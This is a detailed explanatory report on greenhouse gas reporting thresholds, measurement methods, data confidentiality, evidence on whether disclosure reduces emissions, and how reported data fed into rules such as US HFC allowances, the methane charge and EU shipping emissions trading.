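The revision added a category for large releases that the existing methods would miss, such as a well blowout or a tank hatch stuck open. A company must report a release under this category if it reaches 100 kilograms of methane an hour. A leak at that rate for a full year would emit about 24,500 tonnes of CO2e, almost enough to reach the GHGRP's threshold by itself. To calculate the emissions from an event, the company needs to know both its rate and its duration, and a single satellite image shows only the rate.

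EPA also added sources that companies had not previously reported, and gave companies more ways to replace default factors with measurements from their own equipment. The second change addresses the problem in the two-company example, because company B's reported emissions now fall if it measures its tanks and repairs them.

EPA also set up a programme, under a separate rule on emissions from oil and gas sites, to certify third parties who could use aircraft or satellites to find very large leaks and notify the agency. An operator that received a notice had to investigate, and a confirmed leak could then become part of its annual report.

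Oil and gas companies objected that the new rule would raise their reported emissions. Santarsiero, drawing on public records and industry comments, reports that an industry consultant predicted in 2025 that some companies would report four to ten times as much methane as before. Another consultant put the increase at roughly 16 percent in 2026. EQT, a major gas producer, named the rule as one reason its reported methane rose in 2025. Many companies publicly asked EPA to keep the GHGRP while privately pressing it to weaken this part.

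The predicted 16 percent increase across the industry would close only a small part of the gap that researchers have measured. If some companies' figures rise fourfold or more, as also predicted, their earlier reports were poor evidence of what they emitted, even if the companies followed every instruction.

EPA received and answered petitions to change the revision. In August 2024 it also asked for advice on using newer measurement technologies in the programme. The revision was still in force in August 2026, although EPA had proposed to suspend oil and gas reporting altogether. The first reports required to follow it in full, covering 2025 emissions, were due on 30 October 2026.

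Three days before that deadline, EPA proposed to end the programme of certified third-party monitors. EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) cites legal concerns and says the programme may be unnecessary because operators already have other ways to find large leaks quickly. Without the programme, companies would still have to report the large releases they know about, but fewer outsiders could tell them about the ones they have missed.

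### Choosing a method along with a threshold

A threshold determines who must report, but the accuracy of the report depends on the measurement method. How rigorous that method must be depends on what the regulator is counting. Default emission factors are good enough for carbon dioxide from a gas boiler because the owner already meters the fuel and almost all of its carbon ends up in the air. They are a poor choice where emissions depend on faults that nobody is measuring.

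Before relying on the reports, a regulator can find out which situation it faces by independently measuring a random sample of sites and comparing the results with what those sites would have reported. The sample should include enough sites to catch rare large releases. The regulator can also require companies to state which method produced each figure, as the E-PRTR does, and set a date for revising the default factors so that the revision doesn't depend on a new act of Congress. When outside measurements disagree with a company's report, the regulator should use them to decide which sites to inspect before using them to impose a penalty.

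## Deciding what to publish and what publication changes

Once EPA has checked a report, it must decide how much of it to publish. Under the Clean Air Act, most information that companies give the agency is public, but EPA can withhold trade secrets. That exception does not apply to "emission data", which the agency must release even if competitors could profit from it. The public was therefore entitled to know that the food-processing plant described earlier emitted 26,000 tonnes, but it was less clear whether the public could also see the figures used to calculate that total.

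### The dispute over equation inputs

EPA calls the fuel, raw material and production figures that sites use to calculate their emissions "inputs to emission equations". Its regulations define emission data to include information "necessary to determine" the amount of an emission. In July 2010 EPA proposed treating equation inputs as emission data and therefore publishing them. Under the proposal, a production figure that was otherwise confidential could become public if the company used it to calculate emissions.

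EPA usually decides what is confidential case by case. EPA's *Confidentiality Determinations for Data Required Under the Mandatory Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule* (2011) explains that doing this for thousands of reporting companies would have delayed publication, so the agency sorted the data into 22 categories and proposed a decision for each. For data that were not emission data, it asked whether publication was likely to substantially harm a company's competitive position. It settled most categories in May 2011 but postponed a decision on equation inputs because many companies had objected.

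The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, also objected, but out of concern for customers. It warned in its *Comment of the Federal Trade Commission* (2010) that publishing production figures could help companies coordinate to keep prices high. The risk is greatest in industries with few producers, similar products and high barriers to new competitors, and the FTC thought many of the reporting industries had at least some of these features.

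Suppose three lime producers each keep output low to support the price. If the price drops, they cannot easily tell whether demand has fallen or one of them has started selling more. Published production figures would show which company had increased its output, which would discourage any of them from doing so. The FTC recommended keeping the inputs to emission equations confidential.

The argument for publishing the inputs was that outsiders could check the results. The Society of Environmental Journalists noted in *Are Data Behind Companies' Greenhouse Gas Emissions Trade Secrets?* (2012) that EPA's decision could affect whether reports were accurate and whether anyone could hold companies accountable for their emissions. Without the inputs, nobody outside EPA could tell whether a cement plant's low total came from an efficient kiln or a mistake.

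### How EPA settled it

EPA postponed the deadline for reporting the inputs, in some cases to 2013 and in others to 2015, and used the time to ask four questions about them:

1. Is the figure already public?
2. If not, would publishing it be likely to cause substantial competitive harm?
3. If so, could the company calculate its emissions in another way?
4. Could EPA check the result in another way?

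EPA's *Revisions to Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements, and Confidentiality Determinations* (2014) ended the reporting requirement for 378 of the inputs postponed to 2015 and kept it for 151 others. Companies enter 324 of the 378 into the checking software described earlier, which sends EPA only a summary of its checks, and they must keep the underlying records for five years. EPA did not need the remaining 54.

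This ended the dispute without a final decision on whether equation inputs are emission data. The duty to publish covers information that EPA obtains, so EPA avoided it by not collecting the sensitive inputs. Collecting them and keeping them secret would have been more useful to EPA's analysts, but the Clean Air Act would have forbidden the secrecy if the inputs were emission data. A legislature that wants a regulator to see more than the public does has to allow for that in the law.

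Keeping an input confidential also achieves little if competitors can calculate it from published figures. A competitor who knows that the food plant burns only natural gas can work out how much it burns from its published emissions and EPA's standard factor. Confidentiality matters more when the equation has two unknowns. If a lime works publishes 50,000 tonnes of process emissions and a competitor knows only that such plants emit between 0.70 and 0.78 tonnes per tonne of lime, the competitor can narrow the works' output only to between 64,000 and 71,000 tonnes. EPA let many companies with ordinary boilers choose between using the software and reporting their inputs, which meant giving up the right to claim confidentiality.

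### The European presumption

EU law also favours publication. Under the directive on public access to environmental information, a government cannot refuse to release information on emissions on the grounds of commercial confidentiality. If it withholds other information from the E-PRTR on permitted grounds, it must state for each site what type of information is missing and why. Users can then tell a withheld figure from one that nobody reported.

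Europe largely avoided the American dispute because operators reporting to its register give the amount of each release and how they arrived at it, but not every number in the calculation. The production volumes that operators now report are more sensitive. They are not emissions themselves, so the ban on claiming confidentiality does not clearly cover them.

### Whether publication reduces emissions

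EPA designed the GHGRP to inform policy, but publishing the data might also reduce emissions directly. Investors or neighbours could put pressure on a company with high emissions, and managers could discover that their competitors use less fuel. It is difficult to estimate what emissions would have been without publication. Most studies use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in emissions at sites or companies that had to disclose with the change at similar ones that did not.

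Three of these studies found reductions of similar size. *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* (Yang, Muller and Liang, 2021) examined US power plants, and *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) examined other US industrial sites. Downar and colleagues, whom both papers cite, studied a 2013 rule requiring listed companies incorporated in the UK to report their greenhouse gas emissions.

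| Study | Who had to disclose | Comparison group | Change relative to the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | US power plants in the GHGRP, 2004 to 2018 | US power plants outside it | 7% less carbon dioxide per unit of electricity |
| Tomar | US industrial sites, 2010 to 2013 | Canadian industrial sites | 7.9% lower emissions |
| Downar and colleagues | UK-incorporated listed companies | Companies elsewhere in Europe | About 8% lower emissions |

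The studies measure different kinds of publication. US power plants' emissions were already public but hard to find and use. Many British sites' emissions were in the public register of the EU emissions trading system, and the new rule made companies add them up and publish a company total. Tomar's is the only study in which most sites had not published greenhouse gas figures before. The British estimate is also less settled than it appears in the table, since Tomar quotes it as 14 percent.

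### Cheap gas and the power plants

Yang and colleagues used data on 2,055 plants that burned coal, oil or gas. The 7 percent reduction comes from their preferred calculation, and the alternatives gave reductions of about 4 to 10 percent. Plants owned by listed companies reduced their emission rate by 9.9 percent and other plants by 6 percent, but the difference was not statistically significant. Plants owned by members of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, did show a significantly larger reduction, which Yang and colleagues attribute to pressure from shareholders.

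The main rival explanation is that natural gas became cheaper relative to coal during the period. Gas releases about half as much carbon dioxide as coal, so a modest number of plants switching from coal to gas could produce a 7 percent average reduction. Coal and oil plants in the GHGRP were indeed much more likely to change their main fuel than those outside it.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this explanation out, but they argue that the 25,000-tonne threshold is arbitrary, so gas prices should not affect a coal plant just above it differently from one just below. This argument would be strong if they had compared only plants near the threshold, but their sample includes plants of every size. The average plant produced 1.3 million megawatt-hours a year, while half the observations were below 41,000. A large coal plant that runs all year may have much more to gain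 from switching to gas than a small oil plant that runs on a few hot days.

### Shifting emissions to plants that do not report

The same study found no such reduction across whole companies. Companies with some plants in the GHGRP and some outside it had lower emission rates at the reporting plants, but rates at their other plants rose by 25 to 56 percent compared with plants owned by companies that did not report at all. Yang and colleagues kept this conclusion when they published the study in the *Journal of Accounting, Auditing & Finance*, where they say companies "strategically reallocate emissions" to reduce what they disclose.

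If true, this would be a serious problem for any reporting threshold, but the evidence is weaker than the wording suggests. The study measured carbon dioxide per unit of electricity, and moving production from one plant to another does not by itself change the rate at either. About 93 percent of the company-level observations came from companies with at least one reporting plant, leaving only about 50 from companies with none for comparison. One of the company-level estimates is compatible with anything from a 7 percent fall in emission rates to a 24 percent rise.

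The sizes of the plants also matter. The average company in the study owned about five plants, four of them in the GHGRP. Suppose the four reporting plants emit 500,000 tonnes each and the fifth emits 15,000:

Reduction at the reporting plants = 7% × 2,000,000 = 140,000 tonnes

Increase at the other plant = 56% × 15,000 = 8,400 tonnes

If the plants' output stayed the same, the increase would cancel only 6 percent of the reduction. A plant below the threshold cannot emit much more without crossing it, so a company would need many small plants to hide the emissions of a large one. The company-level result justifies checking plants below the threshold, but it does not show that total emissions stayed the same.

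### Learning from competitors

Tomar compared US sites, excluding power plants, with Canadian sites because large emitters in Canada had been publishing their emissions since 2004. US sites had been measuring their emissions since 2010, but the public did not see the first reports until January 2012, so Tomar could examine the effects of measurement and publication separately. Emissions fell after publication. Tomar found no significant fall while sites were only measuring and reporting to the EPA, though that test relied on estimates of their emissions for 2008 and 2009.

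Tomar argues that managers used the data to benchmark their sites against competitors'. The manager of a cement plant may already know roughly how much cement a nearby rival sells. Once the rival's emissions are public, the manager can estimate which plant burns more fuel per tonne and look for the reason.

Several results fit this account. Differences in emissions between sites in the same industry shrank by 20 to 31 percent. Sites that emitted more per unit of output than their competitors later made larger cuts. Tomar found this pattern only when ranking sites by data that managers could have seen at the time, not by more recent data that EPA had not yet published. This makes it less likely that inefficient sites were improving anyway.

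Benchmarking works better when competitors can see each other's output, which is the information the FTC wanted to keep secret. Publishing it could help a plant manager find wasted fuel, but it could also help a group of producers enforce a price. A regulator could reduce this conflict by publishing industry averages, provided the industry has enough producers to hide each one's figures.

The study found little evidence of pressure from investors, customers or the general public. Of the 766 letters EPA received about the rules for fuel combustion, seven came from environmental advocates and none from investors. Identifying the owners of the reporting sites took Tomar 50 to 100 hours, so investors would have struggled to compare whole companies. Reductions were larger at sites in states whose senators favoured climate legislation, which suggests that managers were preparing for future limits.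 If so, publication may achieve less where companies are confident that no limits are coming.

Cheap gas is a smaller problem here than for the power plants, because US and Canadian energy markets are closely linked and Tomar adjusted for regional gas prices. But the adjustment used the previous year's price, so it could miss a quick response to a price change in 2012. Relocation is unlikely to explain the cuts, because they were concentrated in industries that cannot easily move abroad, such as cement. Emissions per unit of output fell by about 7 percent, but that result was no longer statistically significant once Tomar included all the control variables.

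Other research has found mixed effects. Bauckloh, Klein and colleagues found that companies in the GHGRP reduced their emissions relative to their size more than other companies did, but did not reduce their total emissions more. This can happen when companies grow while becoming more efficient. Tan, Luo and Su compared countries and found that mandatory disclosure reduced companies' own emissions and those of their supply chains, though the effect depended on national institutions and culture. Mandatory disclosure may also encourage voluntary disclosure. Wang, in *The Effect of Plant-level Mandatory Climate Disclosure on Firm-level Voluntary Environmental Disclosure*, found that companies with plants in the GHGRP became 9.4 to 20.8 percent more likely to voluntarily publish company-wide environmental data.

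Publishing emissions for the first time could plausibly reduce them by several percent at industrial sites. The evidence for power plants is much weaker, and no study has shown that publication could replace an emission limit.

### The Toxics Release Inventory

The idea that publication reduces pollution owes much to an older American programme. Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986 to tell the public about toxic chemicals at industrial sites. It requires sites to report their releases of each listed chemical but does not limit those releases. Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by almost half between 1988 and 1999, and many people credited the inventory.

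The Toxics Release Inventory's thresholds depend on how much of a chemical a site handles, regardless of how much it releases. The usual thresholds are 25,000 pounds a year for a site that makes or processes a chemical and 10,000 pounds for one that uses it in another way, according to Bennear, an economist who has studied the programme. EPA lowered the threshold for mercury to 10 pounds in 2000 and for lead to 100 pounds in 2001.

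As in the European register, thresholds can exaggerate a decline. Suppose a site processes 26,000 pounds of a solvent one year and 24,000 the next, which puts it below the reporting threshold. Its releases might fall by only 150 pounds, from 2,000 to 1,850, but the public total drops by 2,000. *What do we really know?* (Bennear 2008) uses data from Massachusetts, which has its own toxic chemicals law, to estimate how much reporting thresholds distort conclusions about such declines.

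Even when a site's releases really fall, it may not be producing less waste, because it can send more of its waste for treatment or recycling. Among 11,353 plants that reported in both 1991 and 1997, 41 percent reduced both their releases and their total waste, while 34 percent increased both. In the average state, more plants increased their total waste than reduced it.

Other laws may also have caused some of the decline. Research described by EPA, covering about 31,000 manufacturing plants, found that toxic releases fell more where state law required companies to plan how to prevent pollution. A study that ignored those laws could attribute their effect to the inventory.

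Changes to the list of chemicals provide a better test. If publication drives reductions, releases of a newly listed chemical should fall faster than releases of chemicals that the same site has reported for years. Bennear found that the difference was usually not statistically significant, although a couple of industries showed a small improvement. This comparison would miss any cuts that sites made to all their chemicals at once in response to public attention, but the result is still hard to reconcile with the view that publication caused most of the decline.

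Publishing emissions should create more public pressure over toxic chemicals than over greenhouse gases, because the people at risk from toxic chemicals live near the site and can complain to its owner. Greenhouse gases do the same harm wherever a company emits them, so neighbours have less reason to act. If the effect of the toxic chemical inventory is uncertain, a regulator should not expect too much from public pressure over carbon dioxide.

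### Staying just below the threshold

A company might also keep a site small enough to avoid publication. Researchers usually detect this by counting sites just below and just above the threshold. If the threshold were 25,000 tonnes, and 100 sites emitted between 24,000 and 25,000 tonnes but only 40 emitted between 25,000 and 26,000, some owners would probably be holding their emissions down or adjusting their calculations.

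There is little direct evidence on whether plants stay below the greenhouse gas reporting threshold to avoid reporting. Bennear (2005), in *Strategic Response to Regulatory Thresholds*, examined this question for the Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals. Yang and colleagues found higher emission rates at non-reporting plants, which is consistent with avoidance but does not show that plants cluster below 25,000 tonnes.

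Data on which sites joined and left the GHGRP do not settle the matter either. Tomar found that sites that eventually left the programme had cut their emissions by 33 percent, while emissions at sites that joined later had risen by 10 percent. Owners who only wanted to avoid reporting would not have needed such a large cut, so many of the sites that left were probably shrinking or changing how they operated.

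Avoiding the reporting requirement would rarely pay if paperwork were the only cost. The food plant would save about $7,200 a year, but it would first have to cut its emissions by 4 percent and keep them below the threshold for five years. An owner planning a new site could avoid reporting more easily, because a slightly smaller boiler might mean the site never has to report.

A reporting programme cannot detect this clustering with its own data, because most sites below the threshold are missing from it. Power plants are an exception, since another federal database covers plants on both sides of the threshold. For other industries, a regulator could use fuel sales or air pollution permits to estimate the emissions of sites just below the threshold. It would need to do this both before and after the rule takes effect, because an industry may have many sites of that size for reasons unrelated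 to reporting.

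## Turning reported data into rules

Reports can help a government write a rule by identifying emitters, providing a baseline for measuring cuts, showing what a limit would cost, or supplying the tonnage used to calculate a charge. A government can usually find emitters without reports, but it can't charge companies for reported tonnes unless they report.

### Allowances for refrigerant gases

GHGRP data contributed most directly to the US limit on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), a family of cooling gases. The American Innovation and Manufacturing Act of December 2020 requires an 85 percent cut in US production and consumption of HFCs by 2036. Consumption means production plus imports, minus exports and destruction. EPA issues fewer allowances over time, and an importer must use one for every tonne of CO2e it imports. Importing 100 kilograms of HFC-134a, a common refrigerant, takes 143 allowances.

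Congress defined the consumption baseline as the average for 2011 to 2013, plus fixed fractions of 1989 consumption of two older families of gases, HCFCs and CFCs. EPA's *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2021) gives these figures in millions of tonnes of CO2e:

260.7 (HFCs) + 31.5 (HCFCs) + 11.7 (CFCs) = 303.9

The GHGRP supplied most of the data behind the first number. Since 2010 it had collected reports from every HFC producer and from importers of more than 25,000 tonnes of CO2e a year (about 17.5 tonnes of HFC-134a). Less than seven weeks after the Act became law, EPA was able to publish national totals for the baseline years, list the companies that had reported, and ask for corrections.

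Smaller importers were missing from the reported data, so EPA obtained a list from US Customs of roughly 400 companies that appeared to have imported HFCs between 2011 and 2019, and wrote to all of them. About 130 replied, and only a small fraction of those had relevant data. The new and corrected figures raised the baselines by about 2 percent. The reporting threshold had therefore had little effect on the national total, but an importer missing from the records could have lost its whole allocation. EPA held back 7.5 million allowances, less than 3 percent of the 2022 total, partly for importers it had not yet found.

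EPA divided most of the allowances according to each company's past activity. EPA's *Allowance Allocation Methodology for 2022* describes how it averaged each company's three highest years between 2011 and 2019, then divided by the sum of all companies' averages. Suppose an importer's three best years averaged 2 million tonnes of CO2e:

Share = 2,000,000 ÷ 383,412,342 = 0.52%

Allowances = 0.52% × 273.5 million ≈ 1.43 million

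The real figure would be slightly lower, because EPA first subtracted the reserve and the allowances for certain protected uses. The cap for 2022 was 90 percent of the baseline, but this importer gets only about 71 percent of its own average. The gap arises because companies had their best years at different times, so their averages add up to much more than the country consumed in a typical year.

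Under a reporting-only rule, a company has a mild reason to understate its figures, but once past imports determine future allowances, it has a strong reason to show that those imports were large. EPA compared the reports with customs records and asked companies for invoices or shipping documents where the two differed significantly. It later told HFC reporters to review everything they had submitted for 2011 to 2021, according to EPA's *e-GGRT and HFC Data Reporting related to AIM*. Corrected data then led the agency to amend the consumption baseline in 2023.

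When EPA proposed its HFC allocation method for 2024 to 2028, it worried that companies had stockpiled HFCs in 2020 and 2021 because they knew the law was coming. But its final explanation relied on the pandemic, the less thorough checking of the newer data and the risk of disrupting the market. The importer IGas sued, saying that EPA had ignored recent growth in its part of the market by leaving out 2020. A federal appeals court upheld the method in *IGas Holdings, Inc., et al. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (Pan, 2025). EPA's original worry is a good reason to collect data early, because companies have less opportunity to inflate a baseline if they don't yet know there will be one.

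EPA left HFCs inside imported products, such as air conditioners, out of the baseline, partly because it lacked the data. Some commenters estimated that these HFCs equaled 10 percent of the amount consumed in bulk. The GHGRP covered only some of these products, and nobody had recorded how much of the older gases entered the country inside products in 1989. EPA said that reconstructing the 1989 data would be impossible. It also had other reasons for leaving products out, including the number of importers it would have had to regulate.

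Without the GHGRP's ten years of reports, Congress could still have set a cap, as it had for CFCs. But EPA would probably have needed a cruder way to divide the allowances, because it had only 270 days to issue the rule and two-thirds of the importers it contacted did not reply.

The allowance system is still in force. The Supreme Court declined to hear a further challenge on 22 June 2026, according to The Climate Litigation Database's *IGas Holdings, Inc. v. EPA*. A separate rule on replacing HFCs is less secure. Chemnick (2026) reports in *California sues EPA over delayed climate-friendly coolant rule* that EPA gave industries five more years to comply, and that California, manufacturers and environmental groups all challenged the delay. McKenna (2026) reports in *The Trump Administration Praised a Georgia Manufacturer* that by November a Georgia refrigeration company was suing because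 it thought EPA's rollback had not gone far enough.

### Methane from landfills and oil wells

EPA first required large landfills to collect and control their gas in 1996, long before the GHGRP existed. In 2016 it lowered the threshold for installing controls at most existing landfills from 50 to 34 tonnes a year of organic compounds other than methane (Federal Register, 2016). These compounds escape along with the methane and serve as a measure of landfill gas as a whole.

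GHGRP reports helped EPA update its list of landfills and estimate how many a lower threshold would affect and what it would cost. They were less suitable for deciding whether a particular landfill needed controls. According to EPA (2018), the operator of a landfill with a gas collection system calculates its methane emissions in two ways and chooses the result that best represents the site. EPA could have written the 2016 rule without these reports, but its estimate of the rule's effects would have been weaker. The rule appears to still be in force.

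EPA also issued its first modern standards for the oil and gas industry, in 2012, before companies had filed their first reports under subpart W. Those standards limited volatile organic compounds and reduced methane only as a side effect. IPAA, a trade group for oil and gas producers, says that a court-approved settlement forced EPA to work quickly and that the agency relied on technologies from voluntary programmes (IPAA 2022). EPA then had to revise the rule three times.

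In 2016 EPA added limits on methane itself for new and modified equipment. By then it could use subpart W reports and other studies to estimate which equipment emitted most. In November 2016 it also added monitoring methods to subpart W to match those in the new standards, so that companies could use the same leak surveys to comply with the standards and to report their emissions.

EPA's *Oil and Natural Gas Sector* (2020) rescinded the methane limits, and Congress restored them in 2021. A broader rule followed in March 2024, which also required states to regulate existing equipment. Texas asked a court to review it on the day it was published. EPA postponed several of the rule's deadlines in 2025 and proposed further changes on 29 October 2026. The public has until 18 December to comment, according to Headwaters Wire's *EPA extends comment period on oil and gas proposal by two days* (2026).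 The 2024 rule remains law while EPA decides how much of it to keep.

These standards apply to particular equipment and practices, such as tanks, pumps and leak inspections, rather than to a site's total emissions, so they don't use the 25,000-tonne threshold. EPA also didn't need company reports to know that leaking tanks could be repaired. The reports were more useful for comparing costs with benefits, but aerial measurements later showed that they left out much of the industry's methane. An analysis that relied on them would understate how much methane each repair saves, and could make a worthwhile limit look too expensive.

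### A charge on reported methane

The Inflation Reduction Act's methane charge depended entirely on reported data. *Title 42* of the U.S. Code defines the amount due as the tonnes of methane a facility reports under subpart W above an allowed level, multiplied by a fixed rate. The rate was $900 a tonne for 2024, $1,200 for 2025 and $1,500 from 2026. Without the reporting programme, Congress would have had to create one before it could charge anybody. Reporting errors would also have made the charges inaccurate.

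The allowed level depends on how much gas the facility sells. For oil and gas production, it is 0.20 percent of the gas sent to sale. Suppose a production company sells 50 billion cubic feet of gas in a year and reports 3,000 tonnes of methane and 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. A thousand cubic feet of methane weighs about 0.0192 tonnes.

Emissions in CO2e = 3,000 × 28 + 10,000 = 94,000 tonnes, above the 25,000-tonne threshold

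Allowed methane = 0.20% × 50,000,000 thousand cubic feet × 0.0192 = 1,920 tonnes

Methane subject to the charge = 3,000 − 1,920 = 1,080 tonnes

| Year of emissions | Rate per tonne | Charge under the original law |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $900 | $972,000 |
| 2025 | $1,200 | $1,296,000 |
| 2026 | $1,500 | $1,620,000 |

The owner could reduce the bill by counting its facilities together. If it also ran a gas processing plant that emitted 600 tonnes less than its own allowed level, the charge would apply to only 480 tonnes and cost $432,000 for 2024.

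Congress reused the reporting threshold, but the charge made crossing it much more expensive. Consider a smaller producer that sells 5 billion cubic feet of gas and emits 880 tonnes of methane and 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Its total is 24,940 tonnes of CO2e, so it pays nothing. Five more tonnes of methane would raise the total to 25,080 tonnes. The charge would then apply to all its methane above the allowed 192 tonnes:

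(885 − 192) × $900 = $623,700

Congress could have avoided this jump by charging only for emissions above 25,000 tonnes, or by applying the allowed level to facilities of every size.

The threshold also covered fewer sites than one might expect from the number alone. The Congressional Research Service's *Inflation Reduction Act Methane Emissions Charge* (2025) uses EPA's estimates to trace how the law narrowed the group.

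| Step | Facilities | Methane (million tonnes CO2e) |
|---|---|---|
| Report under subpart W | 2,112 | 58.8 |
| Exceed 25,000 tonnes under subpart W alone | 954 | 39.2 |
| Exceed their allowed level | About 507 | 26.9 |
| Still owe money after owners combine facilities | About 364 | 19.9 |

More than half of the facilities dropped out at the first step. Many had reached the reporting threshold only by counting emissions reported under other parts of the rule, such as those from burning fuel. EPA's national inventory put methane from the same types of operation at 188 million tonnes of CO2e in 2022, so the charge would have applied to only about a tenth of that methane.

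EPA expected the charge to reduce emissions by about 6 million tonnes of CO2e a year between 2024 and 2027 and to raise about $525 million a year. Almost all of the reduction would have come from repairs and new equipment that cost less than paying the charge. Facilities that complied with the 2024 methane standards could eventually have become exempt, so EPA saw the charge as an incentive to cut emissions while those standards took effect.

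### How Congress cancelled the charge rule

EPA issued the rule for collecting the charge in November 2024, and the first payments were due on 2 September 2025. Congress cancelled the rule before then under the Congressional Review Act, which lets it overturn recent regulations by joint resolution. Both chambers passed the resolution in February 2025, and President Trump signed it on 14 March. EPA removed the remaining provisions from the federal code in May.

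The resolution left the charge in the law but barred EPA from issuing a substantially similar rule unless Congress authorised one. EPA therefore had a duty to collect the charge but no rule for doing so. Congress put off the conflict that July by postponing the charge to emissions in 2034, when the rate will be $1,500 a tonne.

Because the charge formula refers to subpart W, EPA cannot simply abolish all oil and gas reporting. Its September 2025 proposal would end most of the GHGRP but restart reporting for the affected parts of the industry in 2034. A charge can therefore protect the reporting rule it depends on, but in this case there would still be an eight-year gap in the data.

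### Factories and ships in Europe

In Europe, limits on industrial pollution came before the pollution register. A 1996 directive required large industrial sites to obtain permits, and the first register grew out of that directive. Reports have since helped officials review the limits. They show which industries release most of a pollutant and whether releases are falling, so officials know where to look first.

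Permit limits come from more detailed data. When the EU reviews an industry, it sends plants questionnaires about their equipment, operating conditions and pollutant concentrations. The register may show that a cement works released 900 tonnes of nitrogen oxides, but not how much was in each cubic metre of exhaust gas or what equipment could reduce emissions. The EU could set permit limits without the register, but choosing priorities and measuring progress would be harder.

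The 2024 revision of the Industrial Emissions Directive also shows why past reports cannot identify every source that needs a rule. It extended the permit system to metal mining and large battery factories. The register already included many mines, but the EU had few large battery factories, and most of the pollution the new rule addresses had not happened yet. The revised directive has been in force since August 2024, and member states had until 1 July 2026 to write it into national law. Lawmakers are considering amendments as part of the EU's effort to reduce paperwork.

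Shipping followed the sequence that many companies expect. In 2013 the European Commission planned to monitor ship emissions first, then set reduction targets, and finally introduce measures such as a carbon price. Regulation 2015/757 carried out the first step. From 2018 it required ships above 5,000 gross tonnage, a measure of internal volume, to report carbon dioxide emissions from voyages to and from EU ports. By the regulation's estimate, these ships made up about 55 percent of those calling at EU ports but produced about 90 percent of the emissions.

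These ships joined the EU's carbon market in 2024, with the same size threshold. The EU used average reported emissions from 2018 and 2019 to decide how many allowances to add for shipping, which came to 78.4 million for 2024. Reports also determine how many allowances each shipping company must surrender. The carbon market counts all emissions from voyages within the EU, but only half from voyages that start or end elsewhere. It also phased in the cost. Suppose a ship emits 10,000 tonnes a year between Rotterdam and New York, and an allowance costs €70:

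2024: 10,000 × 50% × 40% = 2,000 allowances, or €140,000

2026: 10,000 × 50% × 100% = 5,000 allowances, or €350,000

When the EU started emissions reporting and trading together for factories and power plants in 2005, governments set the first caps largely from estimates. When companies published their first verified emissions in 2006, the total was well below the number of allowances. The allowance price fell by more than half within weeks and was close to zero in 2007. For ships, the EU collected six years of reports before trading began, which made a similar mistake less likely.

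The shipping rules remain in force, and the EU is again starting with reporting for smaller vessels. Some cargo and offshore ships between 400 and 5,000 gross tonnage began reporting in 2025, and the Commission must consider by the end of 2026 whether to include them in the carbon market.

### California and Australia

In 2006, California passed a law that required the state to return to its 1990 level of emissions by 2020 and required large emitters to report their emissions. Most industrial sites above 25,000 tonnes first reported their 2008 emissions, and the state lowered the reporting threshold to 10,000 tonnes for many industrial sites from 2011. In 2013, the state introduced a cap with tradable allowances, generally for sites that emitted at least 25,000 tonnes.

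California used reported emissions in setting its cap and deciding how many free allowances to give each industry. Officials could also see sites between 10,000 and 25,000 tonnes, which had to report but did not need allowances. Some commenters had asked EPA for a similar arrangement in 2009. In September 2025 California extended its programme, now called cap-and-invest, to 2045.

Australia passed its reporting law in 2007, partly to prepare for emissions trading. Companies first reported for the year that began in July 2008, with a threshold of 25,000 tonnes for a single site and a higher one for a whole company. The government introduced a carbon price in 2012 for sites above 25,000 tonnes. A new government abolished the carbon price in 2014, but the reporting law remained in force.

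In 2016 a different policy, the Safeguard Mechanism, gave an emissions baseline to each site that emitted more than 100,000 tonnes a year. For most sites, the baseline was first set at their highest reported emissions over five earlier years. This was easy to calculate, but it put little pressure on sites that had already cut their emissions from that peak. Total emissions from the covered sites did not fall much in the first years. The mechanism is still in force, and reforms in 2023 changed how the government sets baselines and made them decline by 4.9 percent a year until 2030. Australia already had the data to set stricter baselines in 2016, so setting weak ones was a political choice.

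### When limits followed reports

The table shows the first year for which companies had to report emissions or activity, and the year a limit or charge first applied.

| Rule | Reporting began | Reporting threshold | Control began | Control threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US HFC allowances | 2010 | 25,000 tonnes CO2e for importers, none for producers | 2022 | None |
| US landfill standards | 2010 | Methane generation of 25,000 tonnes CO2e | 1996, tightened in 2016 | Site capacity, and now 34 tonnes of other organic compounds for most sites |
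| US oil and gas methane standards | 2011 | 25,000 tonnes CO2e | 2016 | Depends on the equipment |
| US methane charge | 2011 | 25,000 tonnes CO2e | Planned for 2024, now 2034 | 25,000 tonnes CO2e under subpart W |
| EU industrial permits | 2001 | Separate for each pollutant | 1999 for new sites | Usually production capacity |
| EU carbon market for ships | 2018 | 5,000 gross tonnage | 2024 | 5,000 gross tonnage |
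| California cap | 2008 | 25,000 tonnes CO2e, later 10,000 | 2013 | 25,000 tonnes CO2e |
| Australian carbon price | 2008 | 25,000 tonnes CO2e for a site | 2012 to 2014 | 25,000 tonnes CO2e |
| Australian Safeguard Mechanism | 2008 | 25,000 tonnes CO2e for a site | 2016 | 100,000 tonnes CO2e |

Where a limit followed a reporting rule, it took effect four to twelve years later. Governments needed less new information when the limit covered only sites or companies that already reported. Australia's Safeguard Mechanism applied only to sites much larger than the smallest reporters, so officials already had data on the sites it covered. HFC allowances applied to importers of any size, so EPA had to search customs records for the companies its reporting rule had missed. A government that may later regulate sites above 25,000 tonnes therefore has a reason to collect reports from somewhat smaller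 sites too, at least for a few years.

### Limits without new reports, and reports without limits

Power plants are the main exception to the idea that the GHGRP prepared the way for limits. In 1990, Congress required large plants to monitor their carbon dioxide emissions. EPA calculated the targets in its 2015 Clean Power Plan mainly from that monitoring and from electricity data that plants already sent to the Department of Energy, so it could have written the plan without the GHGRP.

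The Supreme Court suspended the Clean Power Plan in 2016, and EPA repealed it in 2019 before it had taken effect. EPA has since repealed most of the power-plant standards it issued in 2024. Power plants have some of the most accurate carbon dioxide data of any US industry, but after three decades of monitoring, no federal limit on carbon dioxide from existing plants has lasted long enough to take effect.

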